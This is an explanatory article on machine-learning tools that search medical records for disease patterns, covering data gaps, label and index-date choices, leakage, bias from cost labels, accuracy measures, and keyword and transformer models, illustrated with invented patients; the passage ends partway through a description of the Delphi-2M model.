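# Machine learning on medical histories: finding symptom patterns, and where the clinician's decision begins

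## From medical record to treatment: the steps and who takes them

In machine learning on medical histories, software learns from the records of many past patients which combinations of symptoms, test results and earlier diagnoses tend to come before a disease. It then searches a current patient's record for the same combinations. If it finds one, it can propose a diagnosis or send a notice to the clinician (the doctor, nurse or other licensed professional who decides on the patient's care). Hospitals and vendors call such software clinical decision support, but the law has its own tests for what that term covers.

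The usual aim is to find a disease earlier. In pancreatic cancer, for example, fewer than 10% of patients survive five years, early surgery offers the best chance, and no screening programme covers the general population. Disturbed blood sugar is often an early sign, preceding up to 80% of diagnoses according to an English study of family doctors' referrals, *Primary care referrals and abdominal imaging in people with new-onset diabetes*.

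### What a medical history contains

A medical history is everything that clinics, hospitals and laboratories have recorded about a person over time, and the electronic health record is the digital system that holds it. *Comparing the Quality of Primary Care Electronic Health Record Data* lists what these records usually contain in general practice: personal details, clinical observations, past and current diagnoses, medications, laboratory and imaging results, referral letters and billing information.

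Four kinds of entry in a medical record matter most for software. Diagnosis codes are short standard entries, such as E11 for type 2 diabetes in ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. Laboratory values are numbers with a date. Prescriptions name a drug, a dose and a date. Free-text notes are what the clinician typed during or after the visit. According to *Evaluation of trajectory analysis for disease risk assessment* (Pollington, Denaxas and colleagues, 2025), data protection law in the UK and the EU can severely limit researchers' access to these notes. As a result, researchers there often have to work from the coded part of the record alone.

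That leaves out a good deal. *Is omission of free text records a possible source of data loss* (Price, Stapley and colleagues, 2016) examined how UK general practitioners (GPs, the family doctors most patients see first) recorded blood in the urine, jaundice and abdominal pain. It covered the year before 8,550 patients were diagnosed with bladder or pancreatic cancer, and included matched patients for comparison. According to a later study, *Using large language models to identify prediagnostic clinical features of ovarian cancer*, it found 38% of the symptoms only in the free text. Both studies found that GPs tend to code the alarming symptoms and leave the low-risk ones in the notes. This is a problem for a cancer that starts with vague complaints, because a model would need data on those complaints.

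Clinicians keep these records mainly to care for individual patients, and Verheij, Curcin and colleagues (2018), in *Possible Sources of Bias in Primary Care Electronic Health Record Data Use*, ask how far that purpose limits other uses. At the workshop behind the National Academies' *Diagnosis in the Era of Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Kenrick Cato, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, said that vendors design the systems for billing, regulatory reporting and documentation, not specifically to support diagnosis. Sigall Bell of Harvard Medical School told the same workshop that 21% of respondents to a patient survey had found a mistake in their notes, and 44% of those called it serious.

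A larger gap arises because the record holds only a person's contacts with health care, and most symptoms never lead to one. Elnegaard, Pedersen and colleagues (2017), in *What triggers healthcare-seeking behaviour when experiencing a symptom?*, asked a random sample of Danish adults about 44 symptoms over the previous four weeks. The 49,706 people who answered reported 268,772 symptom experiences, of which 21.7% led to contact with a GP. The share was 9.4% for symptoms that did not concern people at all and 58.3% for those that concerned them extremely, so even among the most worrying symptoms, about four in ten did not lead to contact.

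In a UK survey by El-Osta, Altalib and colleagues (2026), *What are the demographic predictors and barriers to self-care engagement*, 3.3% of people with recent back pain had consulted a GP about it and 42.7% had simply waited. The respondents selected themselves, so these are not national rates, but they point in the same direction as the Danish result. A gap in a medical record may therefore mean that the patient was healthy or that they had symptoms and didn't see a GP.

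### An invented patient

Ruth is invented. She is 64, and over 14 months she visits her general practice four times.

In month 1 Ruth comes for a blood pressure check, and the nurse records her weight as 74 kg. By month 6 she has had a sore back for some weeks. The GP types a line about gardening into the notes, prescribes a painkiller and enters no code. In month 10 she is tired and thirsty. The GP orders a blood test, finds high blood sugar, enters the code for type 2 diabetes, prescribes metformin (a common first drug for it) and advises her to lose weight. In month 14 she returns for a diabetes review and weighs 66 kg, which pleases both her and the nurse. The record doesn't show that Ruth lost her appetite in month 7, well before anyone suggested a diet, because she never thought to mention it.

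The most likely explanation is that Ruth has ordinary type 2 diabetes, lost weight by dieting and strained her back. But pancreatic cancer can also cause diabetes by disrupting insulin production, and doctors frequently mistake that form for type 2. *Primary care referrals and abdominal imaging in people with new-onset diabetes* reports that 0.5–1% of people with new diabetes turn out to have pancreatic cancer, rising to as much as 3% when they also have unexplained weight loss, particularly in older adults. At month 14, nobody knows which explanation is correct.

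### The chain from record to treatment

Suppose that Ruth's practice uses a model that looks for pancreatic cancer. Ten steps lie between her record and any treatment.

| Step | What happens in Ruth's case | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Two weights, a blood sugar result, a diabetes code, two prescriptions and a typed line about her back accumulate over 14 months | Ruth, who chose when to come; the practice staff, who chose what to measure and write down |
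| Label | The model needs a recorded outcome to learn from; here it is a diagnosis code for pancreatic cancer within the following year | The developers |
| Pattern | From past patients' records, the model learns that falling weight and new diabetes often come before that code | The training software, on data the developers selected |
| Risk score | The model estimates Ruth's chance of having the condition at 6% | The software |
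| Threshold | The practice's system singles out every patient with a score above 5% | The developers and the health organisation |
| Flag or suggestion | A notice appears when the GP opens Ruth's record | The software, where and when its designers arranged |
| Appraisal | The GP asks about her appetite, examines her and considers what else could explain the picture | The GP, with Ruth |
| Test | The GP refers Ruth for a scan of the abdomen, or does not | The GP, with Ruth's agreement |
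| Diagnosis | A specialist settles on an explanation of the findings | The clinicians |
| Treatment | Ruth and the specialist agree on what to do, which may be nothing | Ruth and the clinicians |

The table lists the steps in logical order, which differs from the order in which they happened. The developers chose the label, and somebody set the threshold, long before Ruth's review in month 14. They made these choices once, for every patient the system would score. Organisations choose a threshold like 5% based on testing and on how many patients they can follow up.

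The first row already contains clinical judgement. The model can use Ruth's blood sugar because a GP thought her thirst warranted a test. It can use her weight loss because a nurse weighed her twice, which was partly luck. If the nurse had not weighed her in month 1, the software would have had no weight loss to detect. A review, *Quantifying Weight Loss Prior to Pancreatic Cancer Diagnosis*, cites earlier work in which weight loss was significant up to two years before diagnosis, but warns that practices often record weight only when the occasion arises.

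### Three acts that share one name

People use the word "diagnosis" for at least three different acts, and much of the confusion about these tools comes from sliding between them.

Noticing a pattern means seeing that things occur together more often than they would by chance. *Decision support tools for pancreatic cancer detection*, an Australian study of GP records, illustrates how modest such patterns are. New diabetes appeared in the records of 29.3% of patients later diagnosed with pancreatic cancer and 20.6% of those who were not. The figures for unexpected weight loss were 7.7% and 3.6%. Fewer of the patients with cancer had consulted about back pain, 25.5% against 36.6% of the others. A GP who remembers from training that pancreatic cancer can cause back pain might count Ruth's backache as a warning, while a model trained on records like these might lower her score because of it.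 The comparison covers one symptom at a time, so it does not show what the three mean together.

Estimating a probability means assigning a number, such as the 6% in the table, to the pattern for a person with a record like Ruth's.

In the third step, a clinician commits to one explanation of the patient's complaints as good enough to act on, tells the patient, and takes responsibility for revising it if it turns out to be wrong. The clinician and the patient then decide on a course of action.

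A prediction falls short of this in several ways. Of 100 people with Ruth's score, about 94 do not have the cancer, and the score does not show which group she is in. A model trained on diagnosis codes estimates how likely a code is to appear, and its training data label patients whose cancer was never found as not having cancer. It may also be unclear whether the score refers to the present or the future. Pollington and colleagues, who reviewed 62 studies of patients' histories, distinguish models for detecting undiagnosed disease from models for estimating future risk. A score from the first kind would be a reason to scan Ruth now, and a score from the second might be a reason to weigh her again in three months.

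A diagnosis, unlike a prediction, also has to explain the patient's symptoms. Ruth's loss of appetite in month 7 is strong evidence against a successful diet as the explanation. The GP can learn of it by asking her, but the model had no way to obtain this information.

Treatment is a further decision. Of two patients with the same tumour and the same scan, one may reasonably choose an operation with a long recovery and the other care aimed at comfort. A risk score affects that choice only indirectly, by making it arise earlier.

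### Five measures of accuracy

Five measures appear in nearly every study of these models. To illustrate them, suppose a group of practices runs Ruth's model on 1,000 people with new diabetes and weight loss, 30 of whom have pancreatic cancer. The model's results in this example are made up.

- AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it; at 0.9 it gets the order right nine times in ten, and 0.5 is guessing.
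- Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed frequency: of 100 patients with a score of 6%, about 6 should have the cancer.
- Sensitivity is the share of ill patients whom the model flags, here 24 of 30, or 80%.
- Specificity is the share of well patients whom it leaves unflagged, here 873 of 970, or 90%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, here 24 of 121, or about 20%.

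The last figure is lower than people expect from a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, because 10% of a large healthy group is still a lot of people. It falls further as the disease gets rarer. If the practices ran the same model on 1,000 people with new diabetes alone, of whom 1% had the disease, it would correctly flag 8 and wrongly flag 99. The positive predictive value would drop to about 7%, with sensitivity and specificity unchanged. A model can also do well on all five measures and leave patients no better off, for instance because the flag comes too late to change the treatment.

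### Scores and sentences

Ruth's model is the older of two kinds of tool, the kind that outputs a risk score. Pollington and colleagues found three models that share one recent design and were built only for pancreatic cancer. Each risk-score model estimates the risk of one outcome, or of a fixed list of outcomes, and someone has to choose the score that triggers a flag.

The other family consists of language models, AI systems trained on text that can read notes and write answers. Given Ruth's record, a language model might write a differential diagnosis, which is a list of conditions that could explain her symptoms, ordered by likelihood, and recommend a scan. The recommendation may come without a probability, and there may be no threshold that anyone could look up or change. Adam Rodman, a physician at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, described an early case at the National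 Academies workshop. After a patient had died, Rodman gave GPT-4, then a new language model, the patient's signs and symptoms and a clinician's summary of the case. The model's first suggestion was an infection that Rodman's team had missed, and its second was the condition they had treated. The result is striking, but it is a single case, and a clinician had already chosen what to include in the summary.

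Many language models in clinics only search and summarise records. Khaleej Times' *Four billion medical records* (2026) describes an assistant that doctors in Abu Dhabi can now question about a patient's history across the emirate's hospitals and clinics. The doctors remain responsible for checking its answers and for diagnosis and treatment. Still, a summary of Ruth's history that left out her weight in month 1 would mislead her GP just as a wrong suggestion would.

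The American Medical Association's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* reports that 81% of US physicians used AI in their practices in 2026, up from 38% in 2023. Far fewer used it for the work described here. The association's breakdown of the same survey, *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*, reports that 28% used it to summarise charts and 17% for help with diagnosis.

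*Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Pew Research Center, 2026), a survey of 3,488 US adults, found that 3% were open to AI making a diagnosis on its own, 47% were open to it if a human did a final review, and 41% were not open to it at all. A final review puts the clinician's decision near the bottom of the table above, after the flag. By then, the developers have chosen what counts as the disease, and someone has set 5% as the threshold for a GP's attention. Ruth's GP also made choices in months 6 and 10 that determined what data the model had, so the clinician's decision about Ruth may have begun before the final review.

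## Choosing what to look for and preparing the records

Before software can search for patterns, developers have to turn medical records into examples that each pair part of one patient's history with an answer. They choose the condition, the patients, the definition of a case, when the model makes its prediction, how far back it looks, how far ahead it predicts, and whether it uses the notes as well as the codes. These choices largely determine what the finished tool can find and in which patients.

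Ruth can't be a training example, because nobody knows yet what is wrong with her. The developers need past patients whose outcome is on record, such as Martin, who is also invented. His first 14 months match Ruth's, and his record continues after that.

### One patient's timeline

| Month | What happens to Martin | What the record holds | How the developers use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A nurse weighs him | 74 kg | Input |
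| 6 | His back is sore | A typed line and a painkiller prescription, no code | The prescription is input; the line is input only if the model uses notes |
| 7 | He loses his appetite | Nothing | Nothing to use |
| 10 | He is tired and thirsty | High blood sugar, a diabetes code, metformin | Input |
| 14 | He has a diabetes review | 66 kg | Last input; this visit is the index date |
| 17 | His skin turns yellow and the GP refers him for an urgent scan | A jaundice code and a referral | Withheld from the model |
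| 18 | The scan shows a mass | A scan report | Withheld from the model |
| 19 | A specialist diagnoses pancreatic cancer | A diagnosis code | The label: Martin is a case |
| 26 | The 12-month prediction window closes | | A first code after this would not count |

The index date is the date of the visit at which the model makes its prediction. The model's input is the entries up to the end of that visit. Later entries are used only to establish the one fact the model has to predict.

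The choice of condition depends partly on how many cases the records contain. *AI-Enabled Diagnostic Prediction within Electronic Health Records to Enhance Biosurveillance* (Goncalves, Cadena and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained to predict infectious diseases from the records of 4.5 million Kaiser Permanente patients in California. The models performed better on diseases with more recorded cases (a correlation of 0.74) and did badly on the rarest ones.

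A case is usually a patient with a certain code. *Prevalence and Data-Driven Exploration of Pre-Diagnostic Symptoms and Features of Gilbert's Syndrome* (Veeravalli, Horsfall and colleagues, 2025) studied a common and mostly harmless inherited condition in which the liver is slow to clear bilirubin, a yellow pigment. The study counted anyone with one particular code as a case, without checking bilirubin levels or genetic tests. Other developers merge codes. Pollington and colleagues found many studies that cut ICD-10 codes to their first few characters, and one that reduced more than 10,000 codes to 301 conditions. Small errors at this stage can distort the results. *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records* (Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues, 2011) compared an automated selection of pneumonia patients with a carefully checked one and found that mistakes in a minority of cases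 shifted the death rate substantially.

Sick people have more data in their records, so training only on patients with plenty of data excludes healthy people. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, looked at 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care. Those whom anaesthetists rated as gravely ill had about five times as many days with laboratory results as those rated healthy. A model trained only on patients with full records may therefore misjudge somebody like Ruth, who had four visits in 14 months. A patient can also have a thin record at one hospital because they get care elsewhere, a problem that Weber, Adams and colleagues (2017) raise in *Biases introduced by filtering electronic health records for patients with "complete data"*.

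Martin's developers put the index date at his diabetes review. They could instead have counted back from his diagnosis, as Goncalves and colleagues did. Their index date was the day a clinician assigned the code, and their inputs covered the two months before it. Veeravalli and colleagues also started from the diagnosis, and gave each comparison patient the date of the matched case so that both histories ended on the same day. Counting back from a diagnosis is a sensible way to find out what came before it, but it suits a warning tool less well, because Ruth's GP cannot know which visit is the last one before a diagnosis. An index date that staff can recognise when it arrives avoids this problem. For example, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models*, used midnight on the day of admission for nearly all of their predictions at a Toronto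 children's hospital.

A look-back period that is too short can remove a pattern. If Martin's developers had allowed 12 months, the model's records would have started in month 2, missing the first weight, and would have shown no weight loss. For infections, a short period may be enough. Goncalves and colleagues tried periods longer than two months and saw no significant improvement.

The length of the prediction window is also a trade-off. With a three-month window, Martin would count as healthy, since his code came five months after the review. In *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026) used blood tests to predict complications in patients with multiple myeloma (a blood cancer) or ovarian cancer. They chose a 720-day window because a shorter one would mainly have caught sudden problems such as infections,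 and a longer one would have included too many unrelated treatment changes. Their AUC for cardiovascular disease was 0.787 for diagnoses within 10 days and 0.682 for diagnoses within 720 days. Two studies with different windows can therefore report quite different AUCs for equally good models.

A long window also requires patients whose records cover all of it. If Martin had moved away in month 16, his old practice's record would have shown no cancer. About a third of Lübberstedt and colleagues' test examples came from patients who were alive at the last entry but had less than the full 720 days on record. The team checked whether these shorter records had inflated the model's AUC and found that they had, if anything, slightly lowered it.

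### How symptoms get lost or changed

A model that uses only codes misses Martin's back pain. The earlier finding that GPs left 38% of certain cancer symptoms in the free text suggests how common this is. Even a condition's most recognisable symptom may rarely be coded. Jaundice is the main known sign of Gilbert's syndrome, yet Veeravalli and colleagues found a jaundice code in the previous five years for only 3% of people with the diagnosis. Not all of this is due to poor recording, since GPs often find the condition through a blood test done for another reason.

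Adding the notes recovers some of this but creates other problems. Clinicians often copy an earlier note into a new one and edit it. If Martin's GP did that, "sore back for three weeks" might appear in months 6, 10 and 14, and software that counted mentions would treat one complaint as a pain that lasted eight months. Each copy also gives the wrong start date.

Notes also mention symptoms and diseases the patient does not have. A doctor who writes "no chest pain" has asked about chest pain and ruled it out, but a plain word search returns the same match as it would for a patient who has it. Software can look for "no" or "denies" near the symptom, but then it misreads "no improvement in back pain", which describes a patient who does have the pain. "Mother had pancreatic cancer" and "worried about cancer" cause similar errors. These errors can put false symptoms into the training data, and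 the model will learn from them as it does from true ones.

### "Was diagnosed" is not "was ill"

Martin's tumour was probably growing before month 14, perhaps before month 1, but his record gives only the date a specialist diagnosed it. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) notes that a diabetes code is likewise dated to the day of diagnosis, though the patient may have had diabetes for years. The paper also cites a study in which payments for depression screening greatly increased the number of new depression-related diagnoses. A model trained on records from before and after the payments began would have learned that depression was spreading, when more clinicians were looking for it.

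A code also requires somebody to have diagnosed the disease, and some conditions are rarely diagnosed. Veeravalli and colleagues found a diagnosis of Gilbert's syndrome in 0.18% of UK patients, while estimates of its true prevalence range from 2% to 10%. On those estimates, GPs have recorded at most one case in 11. The study compared 9,240 patients who had the code with 150,846 who did not, but by the same estimates, about 3,000 to 15,000 of the second group also had the syndrome. A model trained on this data would learn to predict who has been diagnosed rather than who has the syndrome.

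The diagnosis was also more common in the least deprived areas, at 226 people per 100,000, than in the most deprived, at 120. Deprivation can't cause an inherited condition. The genes behind it may be more common in some populations than in others, which could explain part of the gap, but unequal access to blood tests is another obvious possible cause.

A made-up example shows how such a gap affects a model. Groups A and B each contain 1,000 people with new diabetes and falling weight, and 80 people in each group have pancreatic cancer. Clinicians miss 20% of the cases in group A and 40% in group B, so the records contain 64 cases in A and 48 in B. A model that can tell the groups apart will learn a risk of 6.4% for A and 4.8% for B. With the threshold at 5%, it flags everyone in group A and no one in group B, although the cancer is equally common in both.

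The usual tests would not reveal this if they were run on the same records. Of the people in group B with a score of 4.8%, 4.8% have the code, so calibration is perfect. Testing each group separately would show that the tool catches nobody in B, but anyone who trusted the records would attribute that to lower risk. The gap may also reinforce itself, because patients who aren't flagged get fewer scans, so clinicians enter fewer codes for the next model to learn from.

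A model that couldn't tell the groups apart would give everyone 5.6% and flag them all. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) reports an experiment that tested this with medical images. The researchers relabelled a random 25% of the ill patients in one group as healthy, trained models on the altered labels and on the correct ones, and tested both sets of models against correct labels. When the images made the groups easy to separate, accuracy fell more for the mislabelled group. When the groups were harder to separate, that group's accuracy mostly recovered, because the model applied what it had learned from the other group.

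Ethnic and income groups are probably fairly easy to separate in medical records, even without a field for either, because the groups differ in how often they see a doctor and which clinics they use. Pollington and colleagues found that the studies they reviewed rarely included ethnicity or social circumstances, which probably makes such differences harder to spot.

Unlike the image researchers, people working with real records don't know the correct labels. They can get closer to them by, for instance, testing a sample of patients whether or not a clinician suspects anything. Statistical corrections are another option. *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (2026) uses hidden Markov models, which infer a patient's unobserved true condition from the record. Any such correction depends on assumptions about which patients get missed.

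### When cost stood in for need

In the best-known case of a badly chosen label, the label was patients' health care costs. US health systems use commercial software to select patients with complex needs for programmes that provide extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product on the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

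The hospital's system automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile. At that percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the percentage of patients getting extra help who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The software had no instruction to treat Black and White patients differently. Its developers wanted to find patients who would need a lot of care and trained it to predict what patients would cost, which looked like a good substitute by some measures of accuracy. But the US health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, because Black patients have worse access to care. In this sample, Black patients had more active illnesses than White patients (1.9 against 1.2) but made fewer outpatient visits a year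 (4.3 against 4.9).

The manufacturer found the same bias in a national dataset of more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined predicted cost with the predicted number of chronic conditions, which cut the bias by 86%. NIHCM's *Research Insights*, a digest from a US health-policy foundation, gives 84%. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues from this case that the cost label would have passed a conventional check because cost is reliable and easy to measure, even though the fault lay in the developers' choice of what to predict.

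A recent audit, *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026), isolates the effect of the label more cleanly by comparing two models that use the original study's inputs and differ only in whether they predict cost or the number of conditions. In the model trained on conditions, only a small racial gap remained, about an eighth of a condition. The audit also found a gap by sex that a check for race alone would have missed. The model trained on cost overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's, while the model trained on conditions had no such gap.

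The better label, a count of chronic conditions, is also imperfect because it relies heavily on diagnosis codes, so it would miss a patient's undiagnosed diabetes. Obermeyer and colleagues also looked at laboratory values, which don't depend on a diagnosis but are available only if a clinician ordered the test.

### What a test order gives away

Clinicians usually have a reason for ordering a test, as the GP did in month 10, so the order carries information before any result comes back. Statisticians call this informative presence.

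Agniel and colleagues studied how well the ordering, timing and results of laboratory tests predict survival, using the records of 669,452 patients seen at two Boston hospitals in 2005–06. For 233 of 272 common tests, merely having had the test was associated with whether the patient was alive about three years later. The researchers then compared each test's result with its timing, which included the hour, the day of the week and how long it had been since the last one. Timing predicted survival better than the result did for 118 (68%) of the 174 tests where either helped.

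The white blood cell count shows why. Of patients with a normal count at 4 am, 85.4% survived, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high one. Doctors mostly draw blood at 4 am from patients they are worried about. Testing can also be linked to better survival, as with cholesterol tests, because healthy people have them at check-ups. The 68% figure shows that timestamps reflect much of a clinician's thinking, but not how much a full model would rely on them, because the models in this study were deliberately simple and looked at one type of test at a time.

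This can also mislead researchers about the body. Intensive-care records appeared to show a daily rhythm in blood glucose, but according to *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, at least part of it came from staff testing the sicker patients more often. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes a stroke model that gave weight to colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injuries. These are signs that a person uses a lot of health care, and a model that relies on them will do worse for people who use less.

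*Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) tests how well a model can perform using clinicians' actions but no measurements. The study used 42.9 million admissions to 973 US hospitals. The model was given the patient's details at admission and the list of charges from the first day, such as an ECG, two troponin tests, aspirin and a bed with a heart monitor. It had no test results, vital signs or notes.

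| Outcome | AUC with first-day charges | AUC with the full record |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Stay of 7 days or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The full-record figures come from an earlier study at two hospitals, so the comparison is rough. For death in hospital, the charges model puts 11 in 100 pairs of patients in the wrong order, compared with 5 for the full-record model. That gap isn't trivial, but the charges model comes surprisingly close for one that uses only the hospital bill. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues conclude that many such models may be relying on decisions clinicians have already made, and that a model has to outperform one based on charges before anyone can claim it helps with decisions about individual patients.

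Troponin is a protein that heart muscle releases when it is damaged. Doctors order a troponin test when they suspect a heart attack, so a model can learn to associate the order itself with danger. If the result is normal, the doctor may relax while the model still reports a high risk. The doctor might then order more tests to explain that risk, even though it reflects only the doctor's own initial suspicion.

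The habits behind these signals differ between hospitals. Guo and colleagues trained one set of models on finished test results and another on those results plus the times when staff ordered the test and collected the sample. Adding the times improved 64 of 74 predictions at the Toronto hospital, though the average improvement was small. It did not improve predictions for adult patients in Boston, where the data did not include those times.

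### Leakage and how to expose it

Informative presence becomes leakage when an input reveals the outcome and would be missing or useless when the tool is needed. If the developers had set Martin's index date in month 18, the model would have had the jaundice code, the urgent referral and the scan. It would have learned that people who have an urgent scan of the pancreas often have pancreatic cancer, and its AUC would have been excellent. But that pattern would not help Ruth, because she has not had a scan and the tool is meant to get her one in time.

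Some codes themselves leak the diagnosis. Among the strongest predictors that Veeravalli and colleagues found for Gilbert's syndrome was a code for an unspecified disorder of bilirubin metabolism, which is nearly the same diagnosis in vaguer words. The code belonged in their results because they were looking for whatever precedes the diagnosis, but a warning tool built on it would repeat what GPs had already recorded. The symptoms also needed sorting by when they appeared. Nausea and changes in bowel habits were more common only in the year before diagnosis, and probably led to the blood test that revealed the syndrome. Abdominal pain and fatigue were more common up to five years before.

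Whether a leak matters depends on how the prediction will be used. In the infection models of Goncalves and colleagues, prescriptions were the most informative kind of data, followed by laboratory tests, and vital signs were the least informative. The language-model version used only the names of the tests, not their results. A doctor who has just prescribed the drug learns nothing new from such a prediction, but it may be quite useful to a health department that wants to spot an outbreak a few days before the diagnoses are recorded.

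Developers can use three fairly simple checks. They can exclude records from the period just before the diagnosis, so that the model gets no credit for cases that clinicians were about to find anyway. They can remove test orders that clinicians placed because they already suspected the disease. They can also train a second model on only the number and timing of visits or tests, to see how well those alone predict the diagnosis.

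Lübberstedt and colleagues ran versions of all three on their cancer patients. They first discarded every diagnosis made within 30, 60, 90 or 180 days of the last blood test in the input. With a 90-day gap, the AUC for death barely changed (0.697 to 0.696), while the AUC for bacterial infections fell by 0.062. The AUC for type 2 diabetes fell to 0.589, not far above chance. The 180-day gap removed about half or more of the cases for several conditions, so the results for longer gaps are less reliable.

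To remove traces of clinicians' suspicion from the records, Lübberstedt and colleagues kept only 39 routine blood measurements out of 272 and filled in the missing values, so that the model could not tell which tests a doctor had ordered on a given day. Even after these steps, the data still showed how often the patient came in. A model given only the number of measurements and the period they covered reached an average AUC of 0.649, against 0.734 for the full model. The team rightly takes this difference as evidence that the blood values matter, but the number of measurements and the period alone account for more than half of the full model's improvement over guessing (an AUC of 0.5).

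## Finding patterns in coded histories and notes

Once developers have examples like Martin's, they can train software to find what separates the cases from everyone else. The methods differ mainly in how much of the history they use. The simplest count words and ignore their order, while others also use the date of every diagnosis. A few recent models can estimate the risk of thousands of different events from one record.

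### Counting words in the notes

Counting words in clinical notes suits the study of Alzheimer's disease because patients often mention forgetfulness or low mood years before a diagnosis, and clinicians may write these complaints down without coding them. *Early prediction of Alzheimer’s disease using longitudinal electronic health records* (Li, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) used notes from the Veterans Health Administration, which treats US military veterans. The study compared 61,537 people diagnosed with Alzheimer's with 234,105 people without a dementia diagnosis. The two groups were similar in age, sex, ethnicity, general health, use of care and neighbourhood deprivation. More than 98% were men.

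Six experts listed 122 words and phrases linked to cognitive decline, and software counted them in each patient's notes. The software didn't distinguish "good mood" from "mood dysphoric", and it counted "denies confusion" as a mention of confusion. This may do less harm than expected. Even a denial carries some information, because the doctor probably had a reason to ask about confusion.

Fifteen years before diagnosis, the notes of future Alzheimer's patients contained 9.4 keywords a year, against 8.2 for the comparison group. By the time of diagnosis the figures were 57.7 and 20.3, and the rise was steepest in the last two years. The pattern held when the researchers divided the counts by the number of notes, which adjusts for people seeing doctors more often as they get ill. They also found little difference between the groups in skin terms such as "rash" and "eczema", which suggests that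 doctors weren't simply writing more about everything.

Li and colleagues first weighted each word by how unusual it was, as a step towards turning the counts into a risk score. The standard formula multiplies the number of mentions by ln(N/n), where N is the number of patients and n is the number whose notes contain the word. If "pain" appears in 90% of patients' notes and "getting lost" in 2%, ten mentions of pain count for about 1 and a single mention of getting lost counts for about 4.

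They then trained a random forest, a standard model made of many decision trees. Each tree is a chain of yes/no tests, such as whether the weight for "memory" exceeds a certain value, and the training software picks the tests that best separate cases from other patients. Each tree is trained on a different random selection of patients and words, so averaging the trees' answers reduces the effect of quirks in any one selection.

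The researchers trained separate models for different times before diagnosis and compared the keywords with a model that used only diagnosis codes, prescriptions and abnormal test results.

| Time before diagnosis | AUC with codes, prescriptions and tests | AUC with keywords |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.497 | 0.577 |
| 5 years | 0.552 | 0.663 |
| 2 years | 0.601 | 0.728 |
| 1 year | 0.637 | 0.772 |
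| 1 day | 0.682 | 0.861 |

The notes did better than the coded data at every point, and combining the two added almost nothing. But ten years out, the keyword model did only a little better than guessing. For women the ten-year AUC was 0.514, which is close to useless, though the study included few women.

A prediction made one day before diagnosis gives very little useful warning, because the clinician who enters the diagnosis has probably already heard about the memory problems and arranged an assessment. Li and colleagues left out the names of formal memory tests but included notes from memory clinics and neurologists, where words like "memory" are bound to appear. The comparison was also uneven, because a case's record ended the day before diagnosis, while a comparison patient's ended a year before their last recorded visit, which for most people would have been an unremarkable time.

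The one-day figure shows that counting words can pick up the illness. A hospital might also use such a model to find undiagnosed patients whose notes already describe dementia, though the model would need to be tested on undiagnosed people. The one-year AUC of 0.772 is more relevant to early warning. It was 0.742 with notes from primary care alone, which may be all that a GP's system holds.

Taneja, Boyce and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis, a Decade or more Years before Onset*, reached an AUC of 0.80 ten years before diagnosis, using records from a health network in Pittsburgh. Much of the gap between this result and Li and colleagues' 0.577 is probably due to how the studies handled age. Li and colleagues compared people of the same age, so age couldn't help their model. Taneja and colleagues matched patients only on the date and gave the model each patient's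 age group, so it could order many pairs correctly just by ranking 75-year-olds above 50-year-olds.

### Reading diagnoses as a sequence

Counting how often words appear in a record does not show whether diabetes came before or after weight loss, or how far apart they were. Sequence models keep this information. Many of them are transformers, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT and other language models. A language model splits text into small units called tokens and learns to predict the next one from those before it. In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (2025), Shmatko, Jung and colleagues adapted GPT-2, an early language model, to predict a person's next diagnosis from earlier ones. Their model, Delphi-2M, estimates a person's risk of more than 1,000 diseases at once.

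Delphi-2M's tokens are ICD-10 codes cut to three characters, each paired with the person's age when the code first appeared. There are 1,256 of these plus one for death. The input can also include sex, smoking, alcohol use and one of three bands of body mass index. Ruth's 14 months would add one entry to her sequence, her diabetes code at age 64. Delphi-2M has no input for her blood sugar result, her uncoded backache or the difference between her two weights, so it would miss most of the pattern that makes her case suspicious.

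The second step is to encode time. A language model needs only the order of the words in a text, but two consecutive diagnoses may be a day or 20 years apart. Delphi-2M therefore replaces a token's position with the person's age in days, expressed through a set of waves of different lengths. Together the waves identify an age, somewhat as the slow and fast hands of a clock together identify a time. The researchers also scattered "no event" tokens through each history, about one every five years, because the model's estimates change only when there is a new entry and a healthy person might otherwise have none for decades.

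The next step is attention, in which the transformer computes a weight for every earlier token and combines the tokens according to those weights to make each prediction. It learns to compute these weights during training. In the trained model, a past cancer kept a high weight for years, while the weight of septicaemia (a life-threatening blood infection) faded quickly. The model can't use one code to predict another from the same day, because their order is unknown.

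Finally, the network outputs a daily rate for each disease. If the rate stays constant, the probability of getting the disease within a given time is

P = 1 − exp(−rate × time)

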